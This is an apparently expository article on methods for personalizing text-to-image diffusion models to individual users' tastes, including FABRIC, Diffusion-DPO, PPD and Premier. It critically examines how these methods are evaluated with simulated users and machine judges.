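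FABRIC works through self-attention. This uses the same formula as cross-attention, except that the keys and values come from the half-finished image instead of the prompt, so each location in the picture draws on other locations in the same picture. FABRIC lets those locations draw on the user's liked and disliked pictures as well. At every denoising step $t$, it does the following:

1. It adds noise to each liked or disliked image, by the same mixing formula as in training, until the image is as noisy as the picture in progress.
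2. It runs each noisy reference image through the denoising network and stores the internal values $h$ that each self-attention layer would turn into keys and values.
3. It runs the network on the picture in progress with the prompt. In each self-attention layer, it appends the keys and values of the liked images to the picture's own.
4. It runs the network again without the prompt, this time appending the keys and values of the disliked images.
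5. In both runs, it multiplies the attention weights by factors that set how strongly the reference images count.
6. It combines the two noise predictions by classifier-free guidance and takes the denoising step.

The noise in the first item matters because the network is trained to handle a particular amount of noise at each step. A clean reference image would produce internal values that don't match those of the picture in progress.

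The last item explains why liked and disliked images go into different runs. Guidance amplifies the difference between the two predictions. When liked images influence one prediction and disliked images the other, that difference also points towards the liked images and away from the disliked ones, so FABRIC needs no new mechanism for dislikes.

In the first round, the generator works as usual because the user has given no feedback. After each round, FABRIC adds the newly marked images to its two sets and generates another batch. Processing the reference images roughly doubles the generation time. In a plain implementation, memory use also grows with the square of the number of reference images, so the method suits a short session better than a long history.

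### Feedback from a score and from a hidden picture

von Rütte and colleagues tested FABRIC with two kinds of simulated user. Both ran for three rounds of four images, and after each round the program marked one image as liked and one as disliked.

In one experiment, the simulated user was the Human Preference Score (HPS), a population reward. The researchers drew 1,000 random prompts from the dataset behind HPS. After each round, they treated the image with the highest HPS as liked and the image with the lowest as disliked. They measured progress with PickScore, a different population reward that Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic. The comparison models generated three fresh batches without feedback.

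From the second round on, FABRIC's batches had higher average, best and worst PickScores than the comparison batches. FABRIC also led when the researchers compared the best image found in any round so far, so its advantage was not simply due to three rounds offering more chances of a lucky picture. On this measure, it also beat a version of the generator that other researchers had fine-tuned to raise HPS.

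The experiment sensibly uses one score to choose the feedback and another to measure the result, so FABRIC can't succeed just by exploiting a quirk of HPS. But because both scores reflect a population's preferences, the experiment treats everyone as having the same taste, as von Rütte and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore shows that FABRIC can follow feedback, but not that it can follow an individual's taste.

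In the other experiment, each simulated user had its own target picture. The researchers collected these pictures and their prompts from a website where people post their favourite generated images, reasoning that a posted picture probably resembles what its maker wanted. FABRIC received the prompt but not the picture. After each round, the simulated user marked the image closest to the target as liked and the one furthest from it as disliked. The researchers measured closeness with CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors so that similar ones lie near each other.

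FABRIC's images came closer to the target in the second and third rounds than images generated without feedback. Liked images alone helped, and adding disliked ones helped more. The least similar image in each batch improved especially strongly. This time, though, CLIP both chose the feedback and measured the result, so some of the gain may reflect the features CLIP is sensitive to. The task also differs from learning a person's taste, because a hidden picture fixes the subject and layout as well as the style, and the prompt stays the same throughout. Nobody tested whether feedback on one prompt would improve images for another.

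### When every picture looks the same

Feedback of any kind sharply reduced the variety of FABRIC's images. von Rütte and colleagues measured variety within a batch of $n$ images as one minus the average CLIP similarity between pairs:

$$d = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=2}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \text{CLIP}(x_i, x_j)$$

After a few rounds, the images in the batch became near-copies of those the program had marked as liked. The method encourages this because self-attention lets the generator draw on everything in a liked image. If someone likes a picture of a foggy cabin for its fog, FABRIC can also copy the shape of the cabin and the position of the trees, since it has no way to separate what the user cared about from the rest.

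The collapse also makes later feedback less useful, because a user who sees only near-copies can't easily direct the search elsewhere. The liked images all come from the generator's own output, so FABRIC is good at narrowing that output to a part the user prefers but poor at producing anything outside it.

Using the reference images as feedback only in the first half of the denoising steps gave much better results than using them throughout. Using them only in the second half gave worse results. Von Rütte and colleagues suggest that the early steps are where feedback is useful and that the prompt largely determines the fine details. If so, FABRIC is better suited to preferences about composition and overall colour than about texture.

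To partly remedy the collapse, the researchers tried prompt dropout, which deletes each word of the prompt with some probability. At a probability of 30%, batches were much more varied. Even after three rounds, they were more varied than the first batch made from complete prompts. But the images were also further from the target, because dropout creates variety partly by removing words that describe what the user asked for. For example, the prompt "a cabin by a lake" keeps both "cabin" and "lake" only 49% of the time.

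### Training on pairs without a reward model

FABRIC learns each user's taste from scratch, without using anyone else's choices. The alternative is to train a generator on many people's choices beforehand. The traditional method fits a reward model to those choices, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the generator's score. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, lists the drawbacks: the training is unstable, needs fresh samples from the generator at every update, and can exploit flaws in the reward model.

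Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids these steps by rearranging the objective that rewards high scores and penalizes drift from a reference model. For a given reward $r$, the best possible generator $p^*$ under that objective satisfies

$$r(x,c) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The reward of an image is therefore a matter of how much more likely the tuned generator is to produce it than the reference generator was. The term $Z(c)$ depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model only the difference between two rewards counts, and both images in a pair share a prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels. Training can then fit the generator to the recorded choices directly, with this loss for a winner $x_w$ and a loser $x_l$:

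$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right]\right)$$

This formula is hard to apply to a diffusion model because the probability of a finished picture is a sum over all the denoising paths that could have led to it, which is infeasible to compute. Dang and colleagues set out in full how Diffusion-DPO avoids this sum. The method assigns the reward to a whole path instead of a finished picture. It then replaces the paths the generator would have taken with ones that are easy to produce, made by adding noise to the two pictures. Finally, it uses Jensen's inequality to get an upper bound on the loss that a computer can estimate from one random step at a time.

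What remains is a comparison of denoising errors. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) builds on the same objective:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,T\,\omega_t\,[D_w - D_l]\big)$$

$$D_w = \lVert \epsilon_w - \epsilon_\theta(x_{w,t},c,t)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_{w,t},c,t)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_{w,t}$ is the winning picture with noise $\epsilon_w$ mixed in up to step $t$. For that picture, $D_w$ is the tuned network's error in predicting the noise minus the reference network's error, and $D_l$ is the same difference for the losing picture. The number of steps is $T$, and $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level. The loss falls when the tuned network improves on the reference more at denoising winners than at denoising losers.

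Suppose $\beta T\omega_t$ is 100. At the start of training the two networks are identical, so $D_w = D_l = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training lowers the error on the winner by 0.01 and raises it on the loser by 0.02, the bracket equals −0.03 and the loss drops to about 0.05. The loss would be the same if the error rose by 0.01 on the winner and by 0.04 on the loser. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two errors, a generator can reduce it while getting worse at producing the pictures people liked.

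The formula also applies the same preference at every noise level, although a very noisy picture retains little more than its layout. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes later methods that let the preference vary from step to step. The more serious limitation for personalization is that the formula has no term for the user, so people with opposite tastes move the weights in opposite directions.

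### One generator for many users

Dang and colleagues resolve this conflict with PPD, a method that gives the tuned network a user embedding $u$ as an extra input and leaves the rest of Diffusion-DPO unchanged. In the error terms, $\epsilon_\theta(x_{w,t},c,t)$ becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_{w,t},c,u,t)$, and the losing picture's term changes in the same way. The reference network does not receive $u$. A single set of weights can then favour fog for one embedding and sunshine for another.

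Dang and colleagues compute each user's embedding from four of the user's pairwise choices, using the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision. Giving each user in the training data a separate code would be simpler, but a new user would have no code. For each choice, the model receives the prompt, both images and which one the user preferred. They instruct it to describe the style, quality and aesthetics of each image, explain how the two images differ, and then summarize the differences between preferred and rejected images as a user profile. The embedding is the model's internal state at the last token of that profile. They also checked that these embeddings distinguish one user from another.

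Using the model's internal state instead of the written profile could preserve details that the words leave out. But that state still depends on how the model interpreted four choices. The model also samples its words with some randomness, so the same four choices can produce different profiles and embeddings.

The embedding enters the generator through additional cross-attention layers, one beside each existing layer:

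$$Z' = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V + \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q(K')^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V'$$

The first term is the generator's ordinary attention to the prompt. The second term uses the same image queries $Q$ with new keys $K'$ and values $V'$, which trainable matrices compute from $u$. The layer adds the two results. Training changes only the new layers, which have about 150 million parameters, and leaves the original generator, Stable Cascade, frozen. Training also sometimes replaces the embedding with zeros, so the finished model can run without information about the user.

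Dang and colleagues trained their model on the second version of Pick-a-Pic. One pass through the data took about two hours on eight high-end processors for the version with simulated users.

### Three synthetic users

To test PPD with simulated users, the researchers replaced human choices with three scoring functions. The first user preferred whichever image CLIP rated closer to the prompt. The second preferred the image that scored higher on a predictor of aesthetic appeal, and the third preferred the one that scored higher on version 2 of HPS. The researchers relabelled the Pick-a-Pic pairs according to each score and trained PPD on the results. They then generated images for about 1,600 new prompts, once for each user.

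The comparison included untuned Stable Cascade, Diffusion-DPO trained on the original human choices, and supervised fine-tuning on the relabelled data with the user specified as an input. Three more Diffusion-DPO models, each trained for a single score, served as a practical upper limit.

| Method | CLIP | Aesthetic | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Cascade | 31.97 | 5.33 | 23.87 |
| Diffusion-DPO on human choices | 32.48 | 5.46 | 25.96 |
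| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.26 | 5.56 | 25.78 |
| PPD | 32.66 | 5.92 | 27.51 |
| A separate model for each score | 32.96 | 6.42 | 28.61 |

PPD beat every other method that used a single model. Its image scored higher than Stable Cascade's for 61% of prompts on CLIP, 90% on the aesthetic score and 93% on HPS. It achieved 70% of the gain that a separately trained model achieved on CLIP, 54% on aesthetics and 77% on HPS. That shortfall seems reasonable for one shared generator if the alternative is a separate model for every customer.

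Some of PPD's lead over Diffusion-DPO may come from training on the measure used in the test. PPD was trained on labels produced by the three scores, while Diffusion-DPO was trained only on human choices. Training a Diffusion-DPO model on the pooled, relabelled data without user information would have separated this effect from that of personalization.

PPD could also mix the three users' preferences. During training, each user's embedding was a list of one 1 and two 0s. At generation time, the researchers supplied blends such as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and in their examples each score rose and fell with its weight. This gives some support to the idea that a new user's taste can be a blend of known tastes.

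However, this experiment did not test the hardest part of personalization, which is inferring a user's taste from a few choices. The embedding given to the generator already identified the user exactly. The result shows that a diffusion model can generate images to suit a taste once it has a good description of it.

### A machine judge for real users

To test whether PPD could infer a user's taste from a few choices, Dang and colleagues trained it on real Pick-a-Pic users, computing each user's embedding from four of their choices. They tested it on 277 users from the training data and 192 new users. For each user, PPD and Stable Cascade each generated one picture from a prompt set aside for testing.

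GPT-4o judged these pictures in place of users. It received a few of the user's past choices and the two new images, and predicted which image the user would prefer. The researchers asked twice, swapping the order of the images, and discarded the pair if the prediction changed. On pairs where they knew the real user's choice, the remaining predictions were correct 83% of the time.

The paper's headline result is an average win rate of 76% over Stable Cascade for new users, but its detailed results give 78% for new users and 83% for users in the training data. The difference between 76% and 78% matters little because, with at most 192 comparisons for new users, the statistical uncertainty is about six percentage points either way. The supplement names the judge as GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model.

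The choice of comparison model matters much more, because Stable Cascade had not been tuned on human preferences, while PPD had been trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices. Many of those choices reflect widely shared preferences, such as fewer visible flaws and a closer match to the prompt, so PPD's pictures could win even if the embeddings had no effect. Dang and colleagues also chose a key training setting for this experiment by the PickScore it produced, which is higher for pictures that appeal to people in general.

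A win rate against Diffusion-DPO, which was tuned on the same data without embeddings, would have come closer to isolating the benefit of personalization. For real users, the paper compares PPD with Diffusion-DPO only through example pictures. Those pictures suggest one advantage of an embedding over a longer prompt. When the researchers added the written profile to the prompt, the generator often followed the profile and neglected the original prompt. Bai and colleagues later rebuilt PPD on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and, using a different judge, found that it beat the untuned generator in 58.5% of comparisons.

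### Borrowing preferences from similar users

*Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (Dunlop, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies DPO to editing existing pictures. The researchers tune a language model that writes editing instructions, such as changing a sofa to hot pink, and leave the image model that carries them out unchanged. A graph connects each user to attributes they like or dislike, and a small neural network turns these connections into a user embedding. The loss has one DPO term for the user and a weaker one for the three most similar users, so the system can suggest things the user has never mentioned but similar users like. The training and test data consist of 3,000 invented users and 144,000 preferences. In one study, 50 people read descriptions of ten invented users and picked the edit each would prefer.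 They chose the collaborative method's edit 62% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary DPO and 17% for DPO with a separate embedding for each user. This shows that the edits matched the written descriptions, but none of the 50 people were judging edits for their own taste. In a follow-up, ten real people gave the collaborative edits an average of 4.6 out of 5 for matching their taste. However, they had first ticked their likes and dislikes on a list of 45 concepts, including neon colours, rainbows and butterflies, so they could easily recognize edits based on their answers. The benefit of using similar users may also depend on the invented users, whom the researchers generated from demographic descriptions. This could make their tastes fall into neater groups than those of real people.

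### What a simulated user leaves out

A simulated user based on a score always chooses consistently. Bai and colleagues tested PAT on five synthetic users who chose by an exact weighted sum of five existing scores. After 100 choices, the method predicted between 89% and 91% of each user's other choices, compared with about 77% for real users. The two tests used different numbers of dimensions and choices, so the gap doesn't measure human inconsistency alone. These synthetic users, like those of Barreto and colleagues, also followed exactly the formula that the method fits.

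The synthetic users' tastes also included only what the five scores could measure. If no score responds to film grain, no simulated user's taste can include it, and the test can't reveal that the method would miss such a preference. Written personas have a similar limit, because they contain only what a person or a language model has put into words.

Population scores are especially poor substitutes for individuals. Maerten and colleagues tested how well six such scores predicted which of two images a particular person had rated higher. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 64% (guessing gives 50%). The least accurate was an aesthetic predictor of the kind PPD used as one of its three simulated users, so a generator that satisfies that user may match almost no real person's taste.

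Language models that act as specific people could in principle do better. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X*, using chatbots instead of image generators. They asked 530 people to talk to four chatbots and rank them, then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment as each person, based on their demographic details and what they had written about their values and preferences. Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ones.

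GPT-4o was poor at predicting individual people's preferences. It identified a person's favourite chatbot 40% of the time when given that person's actual conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 69% of cases, so human inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. The order of the chatbots also affected GPT-4o's rankings. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the chatbot listed first as best 45% of the time and the one listed last only 7% of the time, although the order was random.

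Real people slightly preferred a chatbot tuned to them individually over one tuned on everybody's pooled preferences, but GPT-4o reversed that order when it ranked the real conversations. A simulation can be accurate enough to separate good systems from bad ones and still get the effect of personalization wrong, because that effect is small. Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a simple, widely used form of simulation, and that more advanced ones may be more faithful.

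A simulated user's taste changes only if the researcher programs it to. The scoring functions in the FABRIC and PPD experiments stayed the same from the first image to the last, so these experiments didn't test how the methods work for a person who tires of fog or starts to like it along the way.

### Errors that a machine judge can share

Random errors by a machine judge pull any win rate towards 50%, so they make the better method's lead look smaller than it is. If a judge with 83% accuracy were equally likely to be wrong whichever method made the picture, an observed win rate of 76% would correspond to a true rate of about 89%. Systematic errors are the danger, because a judge that favours polished images will overstate the success of any method that polishes, whoever the user is.

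The 83% also covers only the pairs on which the judge gave the same answer in both orders. *TASTE* (2026) shows how much this filter can raise agreement. It tested six vision-language models against the majority choice of five professional designers on pairs of AI-generated graphic designs. When inconsistent answers counted as half right, the models agreed with the majority on 51% to 54% of pairs. On the pairs where a model was consistent, agreement rose to between 55% and 66%. Depending on the model, 44% to 87% of verdicts were inconsistent because the model picked the same position after the designs were swapped.

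Those percentages don't apply directly to PPD. The models were different, the task was graphic design, and about half the pairs had split the designers three to two, which limits how well any judge could do. But they show why a filtered accuracy should be reported with the share of pairs discarded. If PPD's judge had been inconsistent on 40% of pairs, and those were counted as 50% correct, its accuracy over all pairs would be about 70%.

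The judge may also repeat the generator's mistakes when both rely on similar interpretations of the same choices. In PPD, a vision-language model turns four of the user's choices into a profile, and the generator uses the resulting embedding. The judge receives a few of the user's choices, apparently the same four, with the same instructions to describe style, quality and aesthetics and write a profile. If all four preferred pictures happen to contain water, both profiles may list water as something the user likes. The generator would then add water to the next picture, and the judge would count that as a success.

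One profile that Dang and colleagues print suggests how this could happen. It lists front grille patterns and large windows among the things a user's preferred images have in common. Those sound like features of the cars and buildings the user had asked for, and may have had little to do with why they chose one picture over another. A second vision-language model with similar training could easily make the same mistake. None of these studies measured how often that happens, so the risk is inferred from the design of the test.

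A judge given a separate set of the user's choices is less likely to be misled by the same coincidences as the system it is testing. In Bai and colleagues' test, the judge, GPT-5.5, wrote each user's profile from ten recorded choices, one for each test prompt, while PAT learned from the user's other choices and used no written profile. But GPT-5.5 used that profile to judge every pair of new images, so if a profile was wrong, the same error affected all ten verdicts for that user.

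## Ablation experiments on overfitting and incidental features

Suppose a user sees four pairs of pictures and picks a warm-coloured portrait over a cool-coloured landscape each time. The user may like warm colours, portraits, or both. When two possible reasons for a choice always occur together, they are confounded, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

When the user chooses warm portraits over cool landscapes, the weighted-sum model with a standard normal prior gives warmth and portraiture equal weights of about 0.74, as it did for warmth and brightness when the warm pictures were also brighter. It therefore can't predict whether the user would prefer a warm landscape or a cool portrait, and more choices of the same kind don't help. After ten, both weights are about 1.06 and the model gives an 89% probability that the user will choose another warm portrait over a cool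 landscape, but it still gives even odds between the warm landscape and the cool portrait.

One choice between those two pictures breaks the tie. If the user picks the warm landscape after the original four choices, the weight on warmth rises to 1.08 and the weight on portraits falls to 0.40. The model then predicts a 66% chance that the user would make the same choice again.

Real records probably contain many such coincidences, because people keep asking for subjects they like. Pairs made from one prompt usually hold the subject constant, but a method that learns only from liked pictures has no pairs to compare. Two features that both matter to taste can also be confounded. *PreferThinker* (2025) reports a survey in which 100 people picked the most important visual elements from a list of 15, and the top five were art style, colour, detail, medium and saturation. If someone's favourite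 pictures are all pale watercolours, a system can't tell whether the medium or the low saturation appeals to them.

A system could look for the separating question itself. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, do this for robots that learn a task from a person's demonstrations. The robot infers which features the person controlled carefully and which they neglected, such as how close a cup of coffee came to a bystander. It stays confident about the features the person controlled, assumes nothing about the neglected ones, and asks the person to compare two movements that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, the result improved further when the robot also told the person which features to focus on. An image system could ask someone to ignore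 the subject and compare the colours. But the robot starts with a list of candidate features, and a system can't ask about a coincidence between features it doesn't measure.

### Why accurate predictions can hide the problem

Researchers often check a personal reward model by testing whether it predicts choices held out of training. If an incidental feature happens to match the person's preferences in both the training and held-out choices, a model that relies on that feature will pass the test.

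In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with simulated robots. They set a true reward for each of three tasks, used it to label 52,326 pairs of movements, and fitted a reward model to the labels. They then trained one robot to maximize the learned reward and another to maximize the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
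|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward therefore kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head. For the reaching task, Tien and colleagues also removed input features that had no influence on the true reward. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed, but accuracy on held-out pairs rose only slightly.

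The danger comes from optimization, which pushes the robot into situations that the recorded pairs didn't cover. For image generators, this suggests that a mistaken personal reward does less harm when it is used to pick the best of eight ordinary pictures than when it is used to guide a long search or retrain the weights. Researchers have to look at the generated images to see how much harm it does in either case, because a test of its predictions can't show that.

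### How Premier learns an embedding

*Premier* adapts a generator to a user from liked pictures alone. PPD uses a vision-language model to interpret a user's choices, but Premier trains the user embedding directly. The embedding has 30 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, 30,720 in all. Training adjusts these numbers so that the generator, FLUX.1-dev, denoises the user's liked pictures better when given the pictures' prompts.

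This pushes the embedding to store anything that the liked pictures share and their prompts leave out, which could be a muted palette but could equally be water in the background. A liked picture used as a training target carries far more information than the one bit in a pairwise choice, but much of that information is unrelated to why the user liked it.

The embedding acts on the generator through modulation. In FLUX.1-dev, a vector $y$, computed from the prompt and the noise level, controls how each block of the network rescales and shifts its internal values. The original model uses the same $y$ for every token. Premier gives each text token its own version:

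$$y_i^{(j)} = y + \Delta_{\text{shared}}(e_u, e_{p_i}) + \Delta_{\text{distinct}}^{(j)}(e_u, e_{p_i})$$

Here $e_u$ is the user embedding, $e_{p_i}$ is the $i$-th prompt token, and $j$ is the block number. Two small networks, called preference adapters, compute the added terms by cross-attention, with the prompt tokens as queries and the user embedding as keys and values. One adapter's output is the same for every block, while the other's varies between blocks. The same user embedding can therefore affect "cabin" differently from "lake", and in principle a portrait differently from a landscape. The researchers chose modulation because a few extra user tokens would have little influence among the many text and image tokens that FLUX.1-dev processes together.

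When they trained the adapters only to denoise liked pictures, the adapters learned general preferences and largely ignored the user. Their remedy was a dispersion loss, which penalizes the adapters for treating users alike:

$$L_{\text{disp}} = \log \sum_{u'} \exp\big(-\lVert \Delta(e_u) - \Delta(e_{u'}) \rVert\big)$$

The sum covers the other users in the same training batch, and an empty prompt replaces the text so that any differences come only from the embeddings. The loss falls as the users' modulation terms move apart, and it mostly affects users who are close together. For example, users at distances 1 and 5 contribute 0.37 and 0.007 to the sum. Premier adds this loss for each adapter to the ordinary denoising loss, with a weight of 0.1.

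The dispersion loss rewards any difference between users, even one based on an incidental feature, because it does not measure what people like. Only the denoising loss pushes the model to make those differences useful.

For a new user, Premier freezes the adapters and represents the user as a mixture of the training users' embeddings, so training adjusts only the mixing coefficients. With 1,000 training users, that means about 1,000 numbers instead of 30,720. The coefficients still far outnumber the eight liked pictures in the main test, but the result must be a combination of known users' embeddings.

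### What the Premier ablations measured

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures what is lost. Premier's ablations use data from PrefBench, a benchmark that Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *PrefGen*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 50 liked and disliked visual attributes for each simulated user. To make each image, they added a random selection of those attributes to a human-written prompt and used FLUX.1-dev to generate it. Claude then marked the image as liked or disliked according to the user's list. The full collection has 990,998 images and 50,153 simulated users, 136 of whom form the benchmark's test set. *Premier* describes the data as also including real human data, so the users it selected may be a mix of real and simulated.

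The Premier team trained on 1,000 users with 40 to 80 examples each, then tested on 50 new users with eight liked pictures each. Their main measure was the ViPer score, in which a vision-language model by Salehi and colleagues compares a generated picture with 20 pictures the user liked or disliked. They also used CLIP to measure how closely each picture matched its prompt, and LPIPS to measure how much it differed from the picture the user had liked for the same prompt.

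| Version | ViPer score | Share of images scoring above plain FLUX.1-dev | Match to prompt | Distance from liked picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FLUX.1-dev | 0.395 | – | 0.309 | – |
| Full Premier | 0.689 | 88% | 0.318 | 0.599 |
| Without the dispersion loss | 0.450 | 62% | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| Without the shared adapter | 0.482 | 67% | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| Without the block-by-block adapter | 0.492 | 67% | 0.313 | 0.635 |
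| Adapters receive an empty prompt | 0.649 | 84% | 0.307 | 0.623 |

Removing the dispersion loss eliminated about four fifths of the gain in ViPer score over plain FLUX.1-dev and made different users' images much more alike. A generator can apparently reduce its training loss a good deal without learning much about individuals. Removing either adapter hurt the results nearly as much.

Hiding the prompt from the adapters had a much smaller effect, removing about 14% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from changes that don't depend on the subject. The test data may explain this, because each simulated PrefBench user likes the same attributes in every picture. The prompt would matter more for someone who prefers warm landscapes but cool portraits.

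A further experiment on 20 of the test users varied the strength of the dispersion loss. With the shared adapter's weight at 0.1, the ViPer score was 0.70. Dividing the weight by ten lowered the score to 0.56, and multiplying it by ten lowered it to 0.67. The researchers attribute the second drop to the model separating users at the expense of matching their preferences. That drop is small for 20 users, but it is consistent with how the loss works, since pushing users further apart doesn't necessarily move any of them closer to their own taste.

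### When eight pictures are too few

Premier compared mixtures with directly trained embeddings for users with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 liked pictures. With fewer than eight pictures, mixtures had clearly higher ViPer scores. With longer histories, direct training scored higher on ViPer, although mixtures still came closer to the liked pictures on LPIPS with up to 16. The images from the two methods differed only slightly. This pattern would be expected from overfitting, since the directly trained embedding is more flexible and needs more examples before that flexibility helps.

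Mixtures also depend on the size of the user pool. When the researchers trained on 100 users instead of 1,000, the ViPer score for the 20 test users fell from 0.70 to 0.50. The smaller pool gave the adapters fewer users to learn from and each new user fewer known users to resemble, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The clearest sign of overfitting came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the generator's weights. The researchers trained one for each user on the same eight pictures. LoRA scored higher than Premier on the ViPer measure, at 0.710 against 0.689, but its pictures matched the prompt less well than those from plain FLUX.1-dev. One showed two airplanes instead of the three specified in the prompt. A method can therefore raise its taste score while losing part of what the user asked for, so the two scores should be read together. LoRA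 also needed 10.7 megabytes per user, compared with 61 kilobytes for a Premier embedding.

Premier's lead over Bagel, a general image model, was much smaller on other data. The team tested 20 users from PIP, a dataset of people's own prompts and generated images, where each person's preferences are often diverse. Premier's ViPer score was 0.720. Bagel, which received one liked picture and an instruction to transfer its style, scored 0.715. On the original test, Premier had scored 0.689 and Bagel 0.508.

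In another test, *Premier* used four sets of eight pictures to represent real preferences, with each set drawn from one franchise, such as *Genshin Impact* or *Chiikawa*. The paper treats the generated characters' close resemblance to those in the reference pictures as a success. That resemblance could equally be a failure if the aim is to learn how a person wants any subject to look, since someone who likes the lighting in *Genshin Impact* might not want its characters in every picture.

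### Looking for taste inside a vision-language model

PrefGen, the method that Mo and colleagues tested on PrefBench, takes its embeddings from a vision-language model. They first trained the model to predict whether a user would like a new picture, given pictures that user had liked and disliked. They then froze the trained model, which they call PrefDisc, and used probes to find which of its 32 layers contained useful information. A probe is a simple linear classifier trained on a network's internal values. If it succeeds, the information is present in a form that is easy to read, though the network may not use it.

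One probe predicted whether a user liked or disliked a picture. Each test pair contained a liked and a disliked picture made from the same prompt, so the probe could not rely on the subject to tell them apart. This probe worked best on the top four layers. The other probe predicted which of 300 simulated users a set of internal values belonged to, and it worked best on layers 8 to 20.

The best accuracy for identifying users, from layers 8 to 20, is probably about 6.3%, although the table lists it as 63.3%. The table also lists 3.3% for random guessing, which would succeed only 0.33% of the time among 300 users. The column heading includes a factor of a thousand, which suggests that the entries are correct answers per thousand. An accuracy of 6.3% is roughly 19 times chance, which agrees with the paper's statement that its best accuracy is about 20 times the random baseline.

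All the entries also correspond to whole numbers out of 300. If they are counts out of 300, the probe identified 19 users correctly from layers 8 to 20, and between 11 and 13 from every other selection of layers. All of these results far exceed the one correct answer expected by chance. But a lead of six correct answers could easily be luck, so this table is weak evidence that the middle layers work best. In a separate analysis of 17 users, embeddings from the middle layers also grouped the users' histories more accurately than those from the top layers, with an adjusted Rand index (1 for perfect grouping, about 0 for chance) of 0.50 against 0.36.

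Mo and colleagues interpret the middle layers as holding a person's stable tastes and the top layers as holding the details needed to judge a particular picture. The training task offers a simpler explanation. PrefDisc must answer yes or no, and two very different users may both say yes to the same picture, so the last layers can discard whatever distinguishes those users once the answer is settled. If they do, the middle layers may simply retain more of everything in the user's history, including its incidental features.

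### Matching each target or matching the crowd

PrefGen feeds three embeddings to its generator, Stable Diffusion XL. The core embedding comes from the middle layers, the semantic embedding from the top layers, and the image embedding from one picture the user liked. The generator was built for text embeddings, so a small network first converts the semantic embedding into that form.

Mo and colleagues compared two ways to train the translation. Point-wise alignment pulls each user's translated embedding towards the text embedding of that user's own list of attributes. Distributional alignment uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the two collections as wholes:

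$$L_{\text{MMD}} = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are translated embeddings, $b$ and $b'$ are text embeddings, and $k$ measures the similarity of two embeddings. The loss reaches zero when the two sets of embeddings have the same distribution.

Suppose the system can't distinguish two equal-sized groups of users, whose correct embeddings are +1 and −1. The squared error is smallest if everyone gets 0, which is wrong for both groups. This may be why point-wise training often collapsed when data were limited. MMD penalizes giving everyone 0 because the correct embeddings are spread out and the zeros aren't. But if the translation swapped the two groups' embeddings, MMD would still be zero, so it can't ensure on its own that each person gets their own taste, and the generator's denoising loss has to do that.

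| Embeddings supplied | Alignment | PrefDisc score | Style similarity to liked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither of the language model's embeddings | None | 59.8 | 45.0 |
| Core and semantic, without the image | Distributional | 56.8 | 37.5 |
| All three | None | 74.7 | 54.4 |
| All three | Point-wise | 58.0 | 43.4 |
| All three | Distributional | 81.9 | 59.2 |

Point-wise alignment was worse than no alignment, and distributional alignment was best on both measures. The PrefDisc score calls for caution because PrefDisc also supplied the core and semantic embeddings. If it infers the wrong preferences from a user's history, the generator may reproduce the error and PrefDisc may then give the image a high score. The style measure comes from a different model and ranks the alignment methods in the same order, which makes the comparison more convincing.

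The table also shows how much PrefGen relied on the one liked picture. Without it, the core and semantic embeddings gave lower style similarity than the baseline that used neither. Mo and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and replaced one embedding at a time with another user's. Replacing the image embedding lowered style similarity from 59.2 to 53.3, and replacing the semantic embedding lowered it to 58.3. Replacing the core embedding, which is meant to hold a person's stable taste, lowered it only to 59.0. Most of the style seems to have come from a single picture, and one picture isn't enough to tell which of its features the user cared about.

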